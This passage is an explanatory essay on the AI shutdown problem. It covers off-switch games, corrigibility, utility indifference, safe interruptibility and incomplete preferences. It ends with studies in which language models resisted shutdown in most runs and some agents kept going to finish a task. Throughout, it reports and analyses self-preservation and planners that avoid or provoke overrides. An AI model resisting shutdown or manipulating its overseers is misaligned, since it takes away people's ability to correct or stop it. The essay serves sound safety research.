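Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found one way to do this. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is whatever the person wants, but the robot is unsure what that is. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

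| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a person who is never wrong | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a faultless person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The robot must treat the person's decision as evidence about the action. If it treated a stop as a random event, waiting would be worth something between −2 and 0, and the robot would do at least as well by switching itself off.

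Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This stays above 0 until e reaches about 0.43, so the robot should wait even for a fairly unreliable person. The paper more realistically assumes that people are less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 3.4.

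### Confident planners and mistaken ones

The robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. If the probability of +10 is 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 9.5% of the time. At a probability of 0.99 the limit is about 2%, and at 0.999 it is 0.2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the robot is certain of the goal, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs.

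A planner is sometimes right to ignore an override. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a planner that is sure enough of its goal has the same reason to ignore a competent adult, who can also make mistakes. A planner that keeps learning about its goal could therefore wait for permission in its first month and stop waiting in its second.

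Keeping the planner permanently unsure of its goal would make it do its job worse. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from. The proof also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot could learn the same thing from another source, it would have less reason to wait for that decision.

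A more serious objection is that the planner's confidence may be wrong. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.999 to +10 when the evidence supports only 0.6, and the keeper errs 5% of the time. The planner calculates an expected value of 9.97 for acting and 9.49 for waiting, so it acts. At a probability of 0.6, the expected values are −2 for acting and 5.3 for waiting.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can have the same effect. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. That robot takes the action whatever the person orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. This loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, and no orders the person could give would bring the average above zero. Letting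 the person order a shutdown changes nothing, because the faulty robot scores shutting down below carrying on. If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe alternative and switch off any robot that does something else, which gives an average of 0.9.

This objection matters because people want an off switch mainly for cases where something in the design turns out to be wrong. An incentive to accept shutdown may fail in those cases if it depends on the reward function and the prior being right. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works despite large errors elsewhere. The Simplex architecture uses the same idea. But the module isn't enough by itself, because a planner that knows about it may still give higher scores to plans in which the shutdown order never takes effect.

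### Making a stop neither good nor bad

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates or helps with people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report that they are broken. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or creates other programs.

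Soares and colleagues then tried to write a reward function for the shutdown part alone. The planner earns its normal reward if nobody presses the button, and a reward c for shutting down if somebody does. In the park, the usual route is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3c, and the plan that makes a stop less likely is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c. The second is higher whenever c is below 5.5. But raising c too far causes the opposite problem. Suppose a third plan lowers the normal reward from 10 to 9 and raises the chance of a stop to 50%. It is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5c, which beats the usual route once c is above 12.5, and the robot would then try to get itself stopped. They warn that such a system might cause harm on purpose so that people would press the button.

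The planner leaves the keeper alone when c is between 5.5 and 12.5, but the width of this range depends on how much the planner loses by influencing the keeper. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1 on each of the other plans, the range shrinks to between 9.55 and 10.25. If it loses nothing, c has to be exactly 10, the amount the robot would have earned without a stop.

Stuart Armstrong's proposal of utility indifference sets c to that amount, so the planner gains nothing by causing or preventing a stop. However, Carey shows that a version of this proposal fails if a plan that avoids the stop brings even a trivial benefit, such as a chance to use the shutdown hardware for something else. Indifference also gives the planner no reason to keep the off switch working. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts only if any programs the system has created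 have shut down too. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they examined met all their requirements.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A planner that learns from experience can come to avoid interruptions even if its designers never put a person in its model. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Fetching therefore averages 0.5 per attempt, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners value fetching more.

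Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own choice of action, rather than as part of the task. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Many programs keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate toward

r + γ × (value of the next state)

where r is the reward just received and γ discounts later rewards. A rule called Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there. Another rule, Sarsa, values it by the action the robot actually took. Suppose the best next action is worth 10 and an interruption forces the robot to take one worth 0. With r = 0 and γ = 1, Q-learning still moves its estimate toward 10, while Sarsa moves its estimate toward 0. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around 5, and the robot starts to avoid places where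 people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof concerns long-run behavior and requires that interruptions leave the robot enough freedom to explore. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups policy-gradient methods with Sarsa. Developers train many language-model agents with such methods, so they can't assume the guarantee carries over.

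Even where it holds, the robot learns nothing from being carried in out of the rain and will go out again in the next shower. This is intended, because the method assumes that the reward function is already correct. The off-switch game instead assumes that a stop is the best evidence the robot has about what people want.

### Preferences with gaps

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences, which would avoid the need to find an exact value of c. If an agent ranks two plans as equal, a tiny improvement to one breaks the tie, but an agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between the plans both before and after the improvement. Thornley would train agents to have no preference between any two courses of events that end in shutdown after different lengths of time, while keeping ordinary preferences between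 those of the same length.

Suppose the robot might be shut down at noon or in the evening, and it can give up 1 to make the early shutdown less likely:

| | Value if shut down at noon | Value if shut down in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the shutdown alone | 10 | 20 |
| Gives up 1 to make noon less likely | 9 | 19 |

Suppose a planner gets a payoff of 10 if it is shut down at noon and 20 if it is not, and it can give up 1 in either case to lower the chance of a noon shutdown from 90% to 10%. Doing so raises its average payoff from 11 to 18, so an ordinary planner makes the trade. Thornley's agent instead compares the plans separately for each case. Leaving the shutdown alone gives it 10 rather than 9 if it is shut down at noon, and 20 rather than 19 if it is not, so it leaves the shutdown alone whatever the probabilities are.

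To train this, designers give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, so it learns to pick lengths at random. Thorstad describes tests by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) on small grids where agents collect coins. They measured neutrality as

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that a run has length l. With two possible lengths, this is 1 for an agent that picks each half the time and 0 for one that always picks the same. The trained agents came close to the best possible neutrality, and they also collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they had picked.

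Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one 100, a neutral agent still picks each half the time and averages 50.5. The loss has no upper limit, because it grows with the value of the long run. Neutrality also makes an agent reckless. If a careless plan earns the agent 1 more coin whether or not it is shut down at noon, the agent picks that plan even if it raises the chance of a noon shutdown from 10% to 90%, which cuts the average from 19 coins to 12. People could still stop such an agent and retrain it, which is what the proposal is meant to ensure.

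John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will play strictly dominated strategies. For example, an agent with no preference between A and B might swap A for B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that this need not happen. The agent can avoid the loss if it remembers giving up A and refuses to end up with something worse. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the two lines of research by modelling shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which blocking a shutdown instruction should always be worse than some other choice.

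### Override as a cost whatever the goal

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalizes the original argument. Let X be how fully an agent would expect to achieve its goal if nobody ever intervened, v the probability of an override, and L the average loss from one. The agent then expects X − vL. With X = 10, v = 0.3 and L = 10, this gives the 7 that the delivery robot expected on its usual route. As long as L is positive, the agent expects to achieve its goal more fully when v is lower, whatever the goal is.

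Clark calls this claim "nearly analytic", meaning that it almost follows from the definitions. But it depends on the condition that the agent credits overrides with no corrective value. Suppose one in five of the robot's drives would end in damage worth −20, and the keeper's stops include all of those. Without the keeper the robot averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and with the keeper it averages 7. A planner that knew this would have reason to accept the keeper's stops even if it were certain of its goal. The expected loss from overrides therefore depends on what the planner believes about its own mistakes, but not on its goal.

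Clark's second and more original claim is that a goal of human welfare rules out harming the population but doesn't by itself protect the override. If the goal adds up the welfare of a million people and ten of them supervise the agent, those ten account for about 0.001% of the total, so even a serious wrong to them barely lowers the score. The argument fails if the goal treats human control as a hard constraint or counts the loss of control as a harm to everybody.

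This is a good reason not to rely on a benevolent goal alone, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive would be in any real system. Clark's threshold depends on a ratio that the paper stipulates to be one, and the paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such settled agents are.

### How current models respond

Language models don't openly compute scores like these, so researchers have to test how they behave. In a study Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction explicitly took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later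 eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer.

Thorstad concludes that the results are weak evidence of resistance where both the request and the reasons for it are clear. That seems right, and nothing important depended on the maths problems. But the large effect of wording matters, because someone stopping an agent in a hurry may not phrase the order carefully. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

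*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) uses more varied situations. It inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and lets each agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to halt. Agents' reasons for carrying on included putting the task first. The study also examines how easily agents can tell they are being tested, since those that can might behave differently in real use.
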